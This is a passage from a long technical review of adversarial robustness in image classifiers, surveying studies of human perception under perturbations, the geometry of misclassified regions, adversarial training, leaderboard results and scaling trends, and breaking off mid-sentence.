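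For example, one class could lie at the corners of a cube in n dimensions and the other well outside the cube. The first network accepts every point in the cube, including its surface, so it labels all the data correctly. But a tiny random change to a corner keeps it in the cube only if the change points inwards along all n coordinates, which has a probability of 1/2^n. In 40 dimensions, that is about one in a trillion. The second network accepts a slightly larger cube, so it still labels the corner correctly after such a change.

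Penalties on large weights or steep slopes do not favour the second network. Scaling down either network's weights makes its score smoother and shrinks its margins by the same factor, so no label changes. The two networks' weights can therefore be as close together as we like. Bastounis and colleagues suggest that adversarial training could distinguish the two, since it also checks points around the data, but checking all of those points may be infeasible in high dimensions. They also construct cases where a network is very likely to be stable around every training and test point and yet be unstable at some rare future point.

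In the theorem, nearly every small random change flips the label, whereas real image classifiers withstand random noise and fail only when the image is changed in particular directions. The theorem also doesn't show which of the two networks gradient descent would find.

### People as an existence proof

A second argument that an accurate and smooth classifier exists, which Prach and Lampert also make, is based on human vision rather than on distances between sampled images. The evidence that people are robust to small perturbations came from random noise and from attacks on ordinary networks, but researchers long assumed that people are robust to every small perturbation.

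Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered photographs of 224 by 224 pixels to change the answer of an adversarially trained ResNet50. They showed each altered photograph for 200 milliseconds to people recruited online, who then chose among nine kinds of animal, such as dog, frog and crab. The largest perturbations in the main comparison had an L2 size of 30, while two photographs are typically about 130 apart. Random perturbations of size up to 30 do not change what people see.

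People's answers hardly changed when the attack was on an ordinary network. When it was on a network trained to withstand perturbations of size 3, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. In a second experiment, the attack aimed at a particular animal, and people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, within the same limit on perturbation size, had no effect. Showing the images for anywhere from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect does not depend on people seeing them only briefly.

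These perturbations are much larger than the ones that fool ordinary networks. A perturbation with an L2 size of 30 changes a typical pixel value by about 20 brightness levels, and is twelve times the distance at which Szegedy and colleagues found errors on AlexNet. People also needed perturbations about twice as large as a second robust network did to be disrupted equally. Human vision is therefore smooth at the scale where ordinary networks fail, but it can change abruptly well before an image has moved most of the way to another photograph.

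Smaller perturbations have a weak but measurable effect on people. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered copies of one picture for as long as they liked. An attack on several networks had pushed one copy towards, for example, "cat" and the other towards "truck", and participants were asked which looked more like a cat. At an L-infinity size of 2/255, they picked the copy that the attack had pushed towards the class in question 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A network not used in the attack did so 85.3% of the time. People answered differently about the same pair when asked which looked more like a truck, so they were not simply choosing the less distorted picture. When asked directly what a picture showed, people made few mistakes even at 16/255. *What do adversarial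 images tell us about human vision?* casts doubt on such agreement between people and networks. In its experiments, people's agreement with ordinary networks on adversarial images fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and of possible answers.

All these experiments probably overestimate human robustness, because nobody can compute the slope of a person's judgement and use it to design an attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) repeats an earlier suggestion that each person may have individual weaknesses that such studies cannot reach. The comparison at 2/255 is fairer because the network also faced an attack designed for other networks, and it still did far worse than people. Human vision is therefore good evidence that a much smoother accurate classifier is possible, but weaker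 evidence that one can be learned from labelled still pictures, because people learn from moving, three-dimensional scenes and use their eyes for much more than naming objects.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* cites Gaziv and colleagues' result as a sign that better training can remove the errors. It quotes a 2018 exchange between two writers on AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in the learned function that no feasible amount of computing power would remove. Paul Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work with enough data and a large enough network. Both assumed that the classifier should match the boundary people draw, and disagreed only about whether training would achieve this.

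### Ambiguous labels

The argument against a perfectly robust classifier starts with images that may not contain enough information to determine their labels. For example, a photograph that looks like a cat may show a dog from behind. If such an image is a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3, every classifier errs on it at least 30% of the time. The Bayes error is the average of this unavoidable error over all images.

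Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, point out that requiring robustness increases the unavoidable error from uncertain labels. A robust classifier has to give one label to a whole neighbourhood of images, so uncertainty about any image in it can add to the error. They estimate that no classifier can exceed 67.49% certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Published methods had improved from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, so on this estimate they can gain at most another 4.65 percentage points.

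A benchmark that gives each image a single label does not record this kind of doubt, so the separation that Yang and colleagues measured does not refute the argument. But ambiguity cannot be the main cause of fragility. Ordinary networks reach high test accuracy, so most labels must be predictable, and a ceiling of 67% would not explain a robust accuracy of 0%.

Irregular categories could be a bigger obstacle. If the true labels alternated in stripes of width w along some direction, a share of 2ε/w of all images would lie within ε of another class, and narrow enough stripes would make every accurate classifier fragile. If photographs were like this, people's answers should change under the small perturbations that fool ordinary networks, but those answers almost never change.

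### Pixel distance as a measure of similarity

Larger perturbations can change what a picture shows. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that correctly classified 73.71% of CIFAR-10 test images under strong L-infinity attacks of 8/255. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to label the other 2,629 attacked images. The three people were right on about 64% of them on average. The researchers judged that 727 of the images no longer fitted their original label. In 39% of those 727, most of the people saw the same wrong class as the network, and the rest showed no clear object.

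If people labelled all the remaining test images correctly, their accuracy under this attack would be about 90%. Leaving out the 727 images would raise it to about 96%. The study is small and the judges knew the field, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) also describes a picture of a house that both the network and human observers took for a road after a change of at most 8/255.

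These images show that a change of 8/255 can turn a picture of one class into what people see as another, even though the closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are about 54/255 apart. By human judgement, then, the classes come within 8/255 of each other in places, so the distance-based classifier cannot be perfect for changes of that size. The images that deceived people, 39% of 727, make up about 3% of the test set, so such places seem to be uncommon. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that a fixed limit on pixel changes is a flawed test, and that attacks should count only if the picture still shows its original class.

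Pixel distance also fails in the opposite direction, because robustness close to photographs does not determine where the boundaries should run farther away. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that pairs of adversarially trained ImageNet networks classified differently, for example as a lion and as a race car. Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture. On pictures designed to divide it from another network, each network agreed with people 49% to 51% of the time, no better than chance. A person's choice matched the majority of the other participants about 86% of the time. The design of the pictures did not force the networks' low agreement, because in a simulation where people judged as one of the networks did, that network agreed with the simulated people more than 85% of the time.

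On average, seventeen robust networks that were not used to make the pictures agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often. The function that people use is evidently only one of many that can be accurate on photographs and fairly smooth around them.

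## Where the misclassified regions lie and how much space they fill

If a much smoother classifier is possible, ordinary networks must be mislabelling space around photographs that it would label correctly. Researchers have described that space in three ways. Szegedy and colleagues suggested rare pockets, scattered finely among correctly labelled images. Goodfellow and colleagues described broad, continuous regions, which an image enters if it moves far enough in the right direction. Gilmer and colleagues found errors among realistic data points on their concentric spheres. The first two descriptions concern shape and the third concerns location, so a broad region could also include realistic images.

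The explanations of fragility imply different locations and sizes for the misclassified regions. Spikes around mislabelled training images would produce narrow pockets of misclassified images. Untouched starting weights, tilted boundaries and nearly linear networks would produce broad regions that lie mostly off the data. Faint but predictive patterns would also produce broad regions, though photographs vary slightly along these patterns. If fragility follows from test error, a search among realistic images should find errors, and these should become rarer as test error falls.

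### How many directions lead to an error

Suppose an image lies at distance D from a flat decision boundary. A perturbation of L2 size ε crosses the boundary if its component perpendicular to the boundary, and towards it, exceeds D. If k perturbations of this size are perpendicular to one another, they cannot all point straight at the boundary. At best, each has a component of ε/√k in that direction, so at most about (ε/D)² of them can all cross it. By contrast, an attacker could enter a small, distant pocket only from directions close to one another.

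In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used this calculation to search for such sets of perturbations on MNIST. They allowed an L2 size of 5, which changes a typical pixel value by 0.18 and is easy to see. On average they found 44 perpendicular perturbations that fooled a fully connected network, and 25 of these also fooled a deeper one. Random mixtures of the successful directions, scaled to the same size, fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, they found 15 directions, of which only two transferred, but random mixtures still fooled the networks 80% and 63% of the time. The space between the successful directions is therefore mostly misclassified too, which is hard to reconcile with isolated pockets.

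The figure of 44 depends on the permitted size, and doubling that size would roughly quadruple it, so it is not the dimension of the misclassified region. The region beyond a flat boundary has the full number of dimensions, yet this method would still find only (ε/D)² directions into it.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart the boundaries of different networks lie. In the direction of an attack, the attacked network's boundary was 1.64 from the image on average, and a second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first. A perturbation about 20% longer than necessary would therefore typically fool both. Boundaries do not always agree this well, since they also constructed a variant of MNIST on which attacks did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic classifier.

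*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports a similar search on ImageNet, with L-infinity perturbations and a cap of 100 directions per image. For 30% of images, the search found more than 50 perpendicular directions that fooled a standard network. When it was run on an adversarially trained version with the larger perturbations, it found no direction for about 80% of images, but at least 90 for most of the others. Some of the failures may have occurred only because training had distorted the gradients that the search follows.

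Attacks confined to part of image space also point to broad regions. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, allowed an attacker to change an image only within a subspace of v dimensions out of d. For L2 attacks, success depended on

ε · √(v/d).

An attack restricted to a hundredth of the dimensions therefore needs about ten times the L2 size to be equally effective. A linear classifier gives the same formula, because the projection of its weight vector onto a v-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space typically has √(v/d) of the vector's full length. If errors lay in a few small pockets, most subspaces would miss them.

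The misclassified region near an image can be large even if random noise rarely reaches it. A flat boundary at the distance where AlexNet fails, for example, would leave half of all space on the wrong side, yet moderate random noise would practically never cross it. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) argues that the misclassified volume near an image must be very small, because otherwise a few samples of random noise would find it. That reasoning shows only that the network mislabels a small share of noisy copies.

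### Whether each class forms one connected region

Researchers have tested whether images with the same label lie in a single region. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reports that a continuous path within the label's region always connected two points with that label, although a straight line between them might cross other classes. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), 89% of the straight lines between correctly classified pictures of ships stayed within the "ship" region, and paths made of several straight segments within the region connected every pair.

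A connected region could still have holes through it, like a ring. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, looked for such holes in six ImageNet networks. They joined four images of one predicted class into a loop, then tried to stretch a surface across it without leaving the class. Wherever a point on the surface fell outside the class, they moved it back in and refined the surface. This worked for all 6,000 loops. It also worked for all 2,000 loops in trained CIFAR-100 networks, but for only 877 of 1,520 in untrained ones, which had been adjusted so that they didn't give almost every image the same label. When tested on an artificial region with a known hole, the method correctly failed to fill loops around holes larger than its resolution.

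These results don't rule out pockets, because a "cat" region full of tiny pockets of "ostrich" would pass both tests. Removing a small ball from a space of three or more dimensions leaves the space connected, and a surface can still fill every loop by bending around the gap. The surfaces could also miss a pocket because the resolution was half a brightness level at every pixel. For a 224 by 224 image, this is an L2 distance of about 0.76, which is farther than some attacks need to move an image. The tests do show that networks don't divide the images of a class among many separate regions.

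### Searching among realistic images

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, compared errors on and off the data. They first made a set of letters from 1,000 fonts, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random, so that they knew exactly which images were possible. For handwritten characters (EMNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and celebrity faces (CelebA), they had to approximate the data by training image generators that turn a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. Most generators covered a single class, so that changing the code should not change the correct label.

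An ordinary attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.3. For the artificial letters, the possible letter closest to an attacked image was almost always the original, so the attack had moved the image nearly perpendicular to the data. Stutz and colleagues found the same for EMNIST, where they approximated the data around each image with 50 of its nearest neighbours.

However, a random perturbation would also point mostly off the data. With the font and class fixed, the letters vary in six ways, and each image has 784 pixel values, so a random perturbation has only about 9% of its length along the data. Even with the 50 directions used for EMNIST, about 97% of its length is off the data. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measured perturbations for points on circles in a plane and found that 88% were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle, compared with the 11% expected for random directions.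 But in their data, moving perpendicular to one circle is also the shortest way to the other class, so this result does not show a particular weakness off the data either.

In the more informative experiment, Stutz and colleagues altered the latent code instead of the pixels, which kept the search among images the generator could produce. They still found errors, but with much more difficulty. They then trained networks on 250 to 40,000 images. As test error fell, attacks on the latent code succeeded less often, but the success rate of attacks on the pixels hardly changed. Errors among realistic images therefore behaved like ordinary test errors, unlike most of the networks' fragility.

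This result depends on the quality of the generator. The link between test error and errors on the data was clearest for the artificial letters, where the generator was exact, and for EMNIST. It was weaker for Fashion-MNIST, and many of the altered faces in CelebA did not look realistic. A generator can produce unrealistic pictures and miss realistic ones that the classifier gets wrong.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided this problem with artificial drawings of curves. A network had to decide whether a curve crosses itself. A list of 1,200 random numbers determined each curve, and a program computed the correct label, even after an attack had changed the numbers. The researchers trained a 34-layer network on 66 million drawings, over 50 times the number of images in the usual ImageNet training set, without repeating any.

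| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered drawings | 98.75% |
| Strongest attack on the numbers behind the curve | 94.8% |
| Attack on the pixels, L2 size 0.15 | 12.86% |
| Same pixel attack, after training with noise | 92.84% |

The pixel attack changed a typical pixel value by less than one brightness level, yet it made the network misclassify most drawings. The attack on the curve caused few errors, even at sizes large enough to change many of the correct labels. Half of the network's ordinary test errors were on curves that a tiny change would have made cross or stop crossing. Its errors under the curve attack also tended to be on difficult drawings, but its errors under the pixel attack were on curves of all kinds.

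The difference does not seem to be mainly due to searching fewer directions, although that by itself would reduce the number of errors found. Each drawing depends on 100 points along its curve, so drawings can vary in at most 200 of 3,600 dimensions. By Godfrey and colleagues' formula, an attack confined to 200 arbitrary directions would need to be only about four times as long as the pixel attack to do the same harm. The network was evidently much more stable along the directions in which drawings vary than along others.

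Training with noise gives less direct evidence that the errors lay outside the data distribution. Kindermans and Staats reasoned that noise makes slightly perturbed images part of that distribution, so a network that fails only outside it should become robust. But noise could also move nearby decision boundaries away from images for other reasons. Kindermans and Staats note that training with noise works far less well as a defence on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

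Doubling the width of the drawings to 120 pixels raised test accuracy to 99.59% and accuracy under the curve attack to 98.62%, but it made the network trained without noise more fragile to changes in the pixels. A very large, perfectly labelled training set can therefore nearly eliminate errors on the data while leaving errors off the data in place. One possible cause is the slow training in off-data directions that *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* describes.

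### The set of images that a network confidently accepts

Salvatore and colleagues propose that networks are fragile because each class takes up far too much of image space. For each class c, they consider every possible image x that the network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence:

{ x : p(c | x) > 0.9 }.

They call this set the network's perceptual manifold. To sample it, they start with an image whose pixel values are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. They repeatedly change the image in the direction that most increases the network's confidence in the class, resetting any pixel value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit, and stop when confidence passes 90%. They do this from up to a million random starts.

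They measured dimension in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the sample along its principal directions:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the sample varies equally along k directions and not at all along the others, the ratio is k. The second measure, TwoNN, estimates dimension from each image's two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the probability that the second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the first is μ^(−d). When d is large, TwoNN needs an exponentially large sample, so its values for networks are only lower bounds.

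| Network and images | Values per image | Participation ratio, network's set | Participation ratio, natural images | Nearest-neighbour dimension, network's set | Nearest-neighbour dimension, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
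| CLIP, full-size images of scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet (80% confidence) | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |

CLIP scores the similarity between an image and a text. Salvatore and colleagues required a score of 0.6, although real photographs score only about 0.3 against a vague description of their contents. As a control, they used the meaningless prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The images they found for this prompt and for "a photo of a bedroom" all looked like noise, and the two sets had the same dimension. The variety of real bedrooms therefore doesn't explain the high dimension, but the control doesn't show whether the cause is the network or the way the researchers sampled the images.

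To connect dimension with fragility, they modelled a class as a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a cube with D dimensions and sides of length 1. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + [ max(0, √(d/6) − R) ]²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-axes. Two random points in the cube differ with a variance of 1/6 in each direction. The first term counts the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width, and the second measures how far the point lies beyond its edge in the remaining directions. For D = 3,072 and half-axes between 6 and 30, the squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid of few dimensions to about 50 for one of full dimension.

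Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found, as they expected, that networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets and that the search had to travel farther from noise to reach them. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250. One of them reached 71% robust accuracy, and its sampled horses, dogs and deer were recognisable, with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80 for those classes. Almost all the other samples looked like noise. Robust ImageNet networks followed the same trend.

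### Dimension is not volume

A set can have full dimension and almost no volume, so the high dimension is not enough to support Salvatore and colleagues' inference that each class fills much of image space and that networks accept exponentially more images than people do. A cube with sides of 0.01 in 3,072 dimensions has a participation ratio of 3,072 and a volume of 10^(−6,144). A scattering of separate points can have the same participation ratio and no volume.

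High dimension alone does not put an ellipsoid close to a random point. When d = D, the first term of the ellipsoid formula is zero and the distance depends entirely on the half-axes. If they are all 1, the squared distance is about 468, nearly as large as the 509 for a wide ellipsoid with only 20 dimensions. Even the large ellipsoid of full dimension, with a squared distance of 50, is about 7 from a random point. An L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 has an L2 size of at most 1.74, so the model does not explain errors as close as the ones attacks find.

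The classes cannot all fill most of the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that the regions for m labels divide the cube among them, so their average share is 1/m. Each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes has a nearly full-dimensional set, but the combined volume of these sets cannot exceed that of the cube. Isoperimetry also implies that a region needs very little volume to be close to most images. For example, a flat boundary about 2.7 from the centre of the CIFAR-10 cube cuts off only about 10^(−20) of the cube's volume. A typical noise image lies about 2.7 from that boundary, whereas two noise images are typically 22.6 apart.

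The comparison with people has a similar weakness, because the figures of 10 to 20 describe collections of photographs, not all the images that people would accept as a cat. A photograph with a little noise still shows a cat, so the set people accept must also extend in every direction. If the photographs of a class have a participation ratio of 10 and pixel values with a standard deviation of 0.25, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the ratio only to about 13, but noise of 0.25 raises it to about 40. The nearest-neighbour estimate would rise sharply if the collection contained many faintly noisy copies of each photograph. Nobody has measured the human set in a comparable way.

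### Starting the search from noise

Images of pure noise with D values each vary equally in all D directions, but in a sample of N images, chance differences between directions lower the participation ratio to about D / (1 + D/N). For a million CIFAR-sized noise images (D = 3,072), this is 3,063, almost exactly the value for the standard network's set. For a million noise images with D = 150,528, it is about 131,000, close to the value for ResNet50.

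The search barely moves the noise before a standard network becomes confident, so the final images keep nearly all of the variation they started with. If the search started from photographs and moved them equally little, the participation ratio would stay close to that of photographs. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from natural images and found slightly shorter distances that closely tracked those from noise, but they reported no dimensions for that sample. The result for the standard network is good evidence that confident errors lie close to almost any starting image, but the figure of 3,060 mainly reflects the variation in the starting images.

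Starting the searches from noise does not fully explain the results, because the same starts gave a ratio of only about 250 for the most robust networks. In the networks with the lowest-dimensional sets, the search travelled a squared distance of about 600, more than the 512 between two random noise images, and so lost most of the original variation. The networks do differ, but a short search preserves the noise and a long one replaces it, so part of the correlation between dimension and distance comes from the method. A low ratio may also mean that many searches end in similar places, even if the full set is much larger.

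High dimension can also occur alongside considerable robustness around photographs. One of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43%, yet its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs.

An earlier method does not depend on how widely the final images are spread. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) searched random flat slices of image space, each passing through a training image, for images of a different class. In three dimensions, a line usually meets a plane but not another line. In general, a slice usually meets a flat set if their dimensions add up to at least that of the whole space. The researchers therefore took the dimension of the smallest slice that reliably reached 50% confidence and subtracted it from 3,072, the dimension of CIFAR-10 image space. This gave a dimension above 3,000 for every CIFAR-10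 class. They report that the choice of starting images had no effect.

So slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to reach any class. Even at its closest, such a slice is typically at least about 99% as far from a given point as the starting image is, so it would almost always miss a small pocket. The result suggests that the regions are very wide as seen from the starting image, or that there are an enormous number of pockets. It doesn't show that they are close, because the search could travel any distance within the slice.

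Fort and colleagues also found that networks with higher-dimensional classes were more robust to random noise and other image corruptions, the opposite of the 2026 trend for adversarial robustness. They compared ordinary networks, whereas most of the 18 networks had adversarial training. The two studies also measured dimension differently. Dimension alone therefore does not indicate how robust a network is.

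### What the location of errors cannot settle

Measurements near ordinary images suggest that misclassified images form broad regions rather than rare pockets, and in experiments with known generators most of the errors lie off the data. The location of the errors is less certain for photographs, because nobody can say exactly which images are realistic. A generator with a short latent code would not reproduce the faintest patterns in photographs, even if those patterns predict the label. A perturbation along such a pattern would then count as off the data, just like one that exploits untouched weights. These experiments therefore cannot distinguish between the two explanations or show how much of image space the misclassified regions fill.

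## Whether more data, larger models and different training close the gaps

The five explanations of fragility predict different results if researchers change only the number of training images, the number of parameters, the resolution or the training objective. Such experiments might therefore distinguish between the explanations, which mapping the misclassified regions does not do.

| Explanation | More images | More parameters | Higher resolution | Training for robustness |
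|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few images | Large gain | No gain once the network can fit the images | No change if the intrinsic dimension stays the same | Success on training images, failure on new ones |
| Too few parameters | No gain, or a loss | Large gain | A loss if the effective dimension rises | Failure even on training images |
| High-dimensional geometry | Slow gain | Slow gain | Errors closer, relative to the size of the image | Gain only if errors in noise become rarer |
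| Unconstrained directions | Little change | Little change | A loss, from extra unconstrained directions | Large gain, at little cost in ordinary accuracy |
| Faint patterns | No gain | No gain | A loss if the finer detail predicts the label | Large gain, at a clear cost in ordinary accuracy |

The second row follows from the law of robustness, which gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant proportional to √(nd/p). Doubling the number of parameters p lowers the bound by a factor of 1.4, and doubling the number of images n raises it by the same factor. The gains in the third row are slow because the distance to a flat boundary depends only weakly on the error rate in noise. Cutting that rate a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, increases the distance only 1.6 times, from 2.33σ to 3.72σ.

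Training may leave some directions unconstrained, in which case extra photographs hardly help because they vary in the same few directions as the old ones. Networks may instead rely on faint patterns, which they would learn more exactly from extra photographs. Training for robustness is therefore the most informative change, because the resulting loss of ordinary accuracy should depend on which explanation is right.

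### Adversarial training

Ordinary training lowers the average loss at the training images themselves. Adversarial training, which Aleksander Madry and co-workers put into its standard form, lowers the average of the worst loss near each image:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its label and δ for a perturbation of size at most ε. For each batch of images, an attack searches for harmful perturbations, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Bartoldson and colleagues put the cost of a training step with the usual ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary step.

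The worst loss in the ball around an image is at least as high as the loss on the image itself, so a network that keeps the worst loss low also has low ordinary loss. Low ordinary loss doesn't guarantee low loss elsewhere in the ball. If each of the 3,072 stored values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to 8/255 (the L-infinity limit), each can take up to 17 levels. The ball then contains up to 17^3,072, or about 10^3,780, images, and the network has to label all of them correctly.

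A linear classifier shows how the new objective reaches directions in which the images do not vary. The worst L2 perturbation of size ε lowers the score for the correct label by ε times the length of the weight vector w, so the logistic loss becomes

log( 1 + exp( −y · (w · x) + ε‖w‖ ) ).

The term ε‖w‖ depends on every weight, including those whose input is zero in every training image. Ordinary gradient descent leaves these weights at their random starting values, but adversarial training shrinks them at every step.

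The objective also suppresses faint patterns. In the earlier example with one strong and one faint Gaussian coordinate, the most accurate classifier relies mainly on the faint one. The linear classifier that does best under L2 perturbations of size 0.02 gives the faint coordinate only about 0.6 times the weight of the strong one. Its ordinary accuracy is almost 15 points lower as a result, and no amount of data would recover the loss.

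Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 and found that it was far more robust on its training images than on new ones. This fits the explanation that the training set is too small and, at least for CIFAR-10, contradicts the explanation that the network is too small.

### Robust overfitting

The gap in accuracy between training and test images can widen during training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows this for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images altered by a ten-step attack. Robust accuracy (accuracy on attacked images) jumped on the test set when the training algorithm first reduced its step size, after 100 passes through the data. It then fell significantly as training continued, an effect called robust overfitting.

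The likely reason is that the network keeps lowering the worst loss around its 50,000 training images by fitting details that do not recur around new images. The simplest remedy is to stop training at the peak. Another is to show the network each image only once, which requires far more images than CIFAR-10 contains.

### The best results so far

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, maintains leaderboards of robust networks. It tests each network with AutoAttack and accepts results from stronger attacks when someone finds them. It excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation for each image, because these often only make attacks harder to compute. The table gives the highest robust accuracy on four of the leaderboards.

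| Test | Perturbation size | Best robust accuracy | The same network's ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% |

Networks with ordinary training score 0% on both CIFAR-10 tests and on ImageNet. Adversarial training is a large improvement, and its results have risen considerably since Madry's group reached 44.04% on CIFAR-10 in 2018. But Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the newest networks on the leaderboards date from 2024. More recent methods tested on mid-sized networks do not come close to the record. One 2026 method, reported in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, correctly labels 86.36% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and between 48% and 60% under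 various attacks at 8/255.

All these robust accuracies are upper bounds, and some have already fallen. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which would be the record, but RobustBench lists it at 73.10% after a stronger attack. Its ImageNet score fell from 62.12% to 58.92%. A 2021 network fell further, from 71.28% to 64.20%, when researchers tried perturbations designed against a different network.

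The robustness is also specific to the kind of change used in training. Croce and colleagues tested 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network labelled 74.4% of them correctly, while three networks trained to withstand L-infinity perturbations labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image corruption, but resistance to small pixel changes does not make a network stable under all of them.

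### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Bunzel compared 186 robust networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust ones were less accurate on unaltered images by 7.6 percentage points for CIFAR-10 at L-infinity 8/255, 3.5 points for CIFAR-10 at L2 0.5, 17.5 points for CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points for ImageNet. In about half of the comparisons, the designs were only similar. Without those comparisons, the gaps were 7.9, 4.0, 14.0 and 8.5 points.

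The faint-pattern explanation predicts that adversarial training will lower ordinary accuracy. If the training only removed leftover weights in directions where photographs do not vary, ordinary accuracy should hardly change.

The loss of ordinary accuracy from robust training has shrunk over time, though. Madry's network had an ordinary accuracy of 87.14%, and the current CIFAR-10 record holder is better by 6.5 points on unaltered images and by almost 30 under attack. In the Gaussian example, better training does not reduce the loss, so the part that has disappeared must have come from poor generalisation. It is hard to tell how much loss remains. The record holder is only 1.1 points below the ordinary network on the same leaderboard, but it learned from hundreds of millions of extra images, and the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers reach 99.5%.

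Combining networks can further reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy that comes with robustness. One entry on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard mixes the outputs of an ordinary and a robust network, and reaches 95.19% ordinary and 69.71% robust accuracy.

### Real and synthetic images

Most recent progress on CIFAR-10 came with synthetic images, which an image generator produces in the style of the dataset. The leaderboard includes several networks of the same design, WideResNet-70-16, that differ mainly in their training images.

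| Training images | Year | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, L-infinity 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| CIFAR-10 and outside photographs | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10 and 100 million synthetic images | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| CIFAR-10 and 50 million synthetic images from a better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The researchers also changed other details of training between 2020 and 2023, so the images may not account for the whole gain. Even so, a rise of 13.6 points with the same network design suggests that network size was not the main limit.

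The result also bears on the claim that 50,000 photographs contain too little information. RobustBench does not count networks trained on synthetic images as using outside data. A generator that learned from the CIFAR-10 photographs can add only its own assumptions about what pictures look like, and those evidently helped more than the outside photographs did. The 50,000 images therefore allowed a much more robust classifier than direct training produced. Such assumptions could not have helped in the problems that Prach and Lampert built for their theorem, because there the label of one pattern gives no information about the label of any other.

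### Fitted trends and a predicted ceiling

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, fitted trends to results at different scales and found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. They also struggled to reproduce some of the best published methods, which apparently depend on small details of the training set-up.

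Bartoldson and colleagues ran a larger study on CIFAR-10. They trained eight WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and showed each image only once. They also varied the quality of the images, which they measured by FID, a statistical distance between synthetic and real images that is zero for a perfect match. For images of a given quality, they fitted the test loss with

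loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images and the other symbols are fitted constants. With unlimited images the loss still cannot drop below A/N^α + E, and with unlimited parameters it cannot drop below B/D^β + E. Changing either one alone therefore brings diminishing returns. Prach and Lampert saw the same pattern in networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant, where the benefit of extra images eventually ran out unless the network grew too.

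For a fixed amount of computation C, which is roughly proportional to N · D, the lowest loss occurs when

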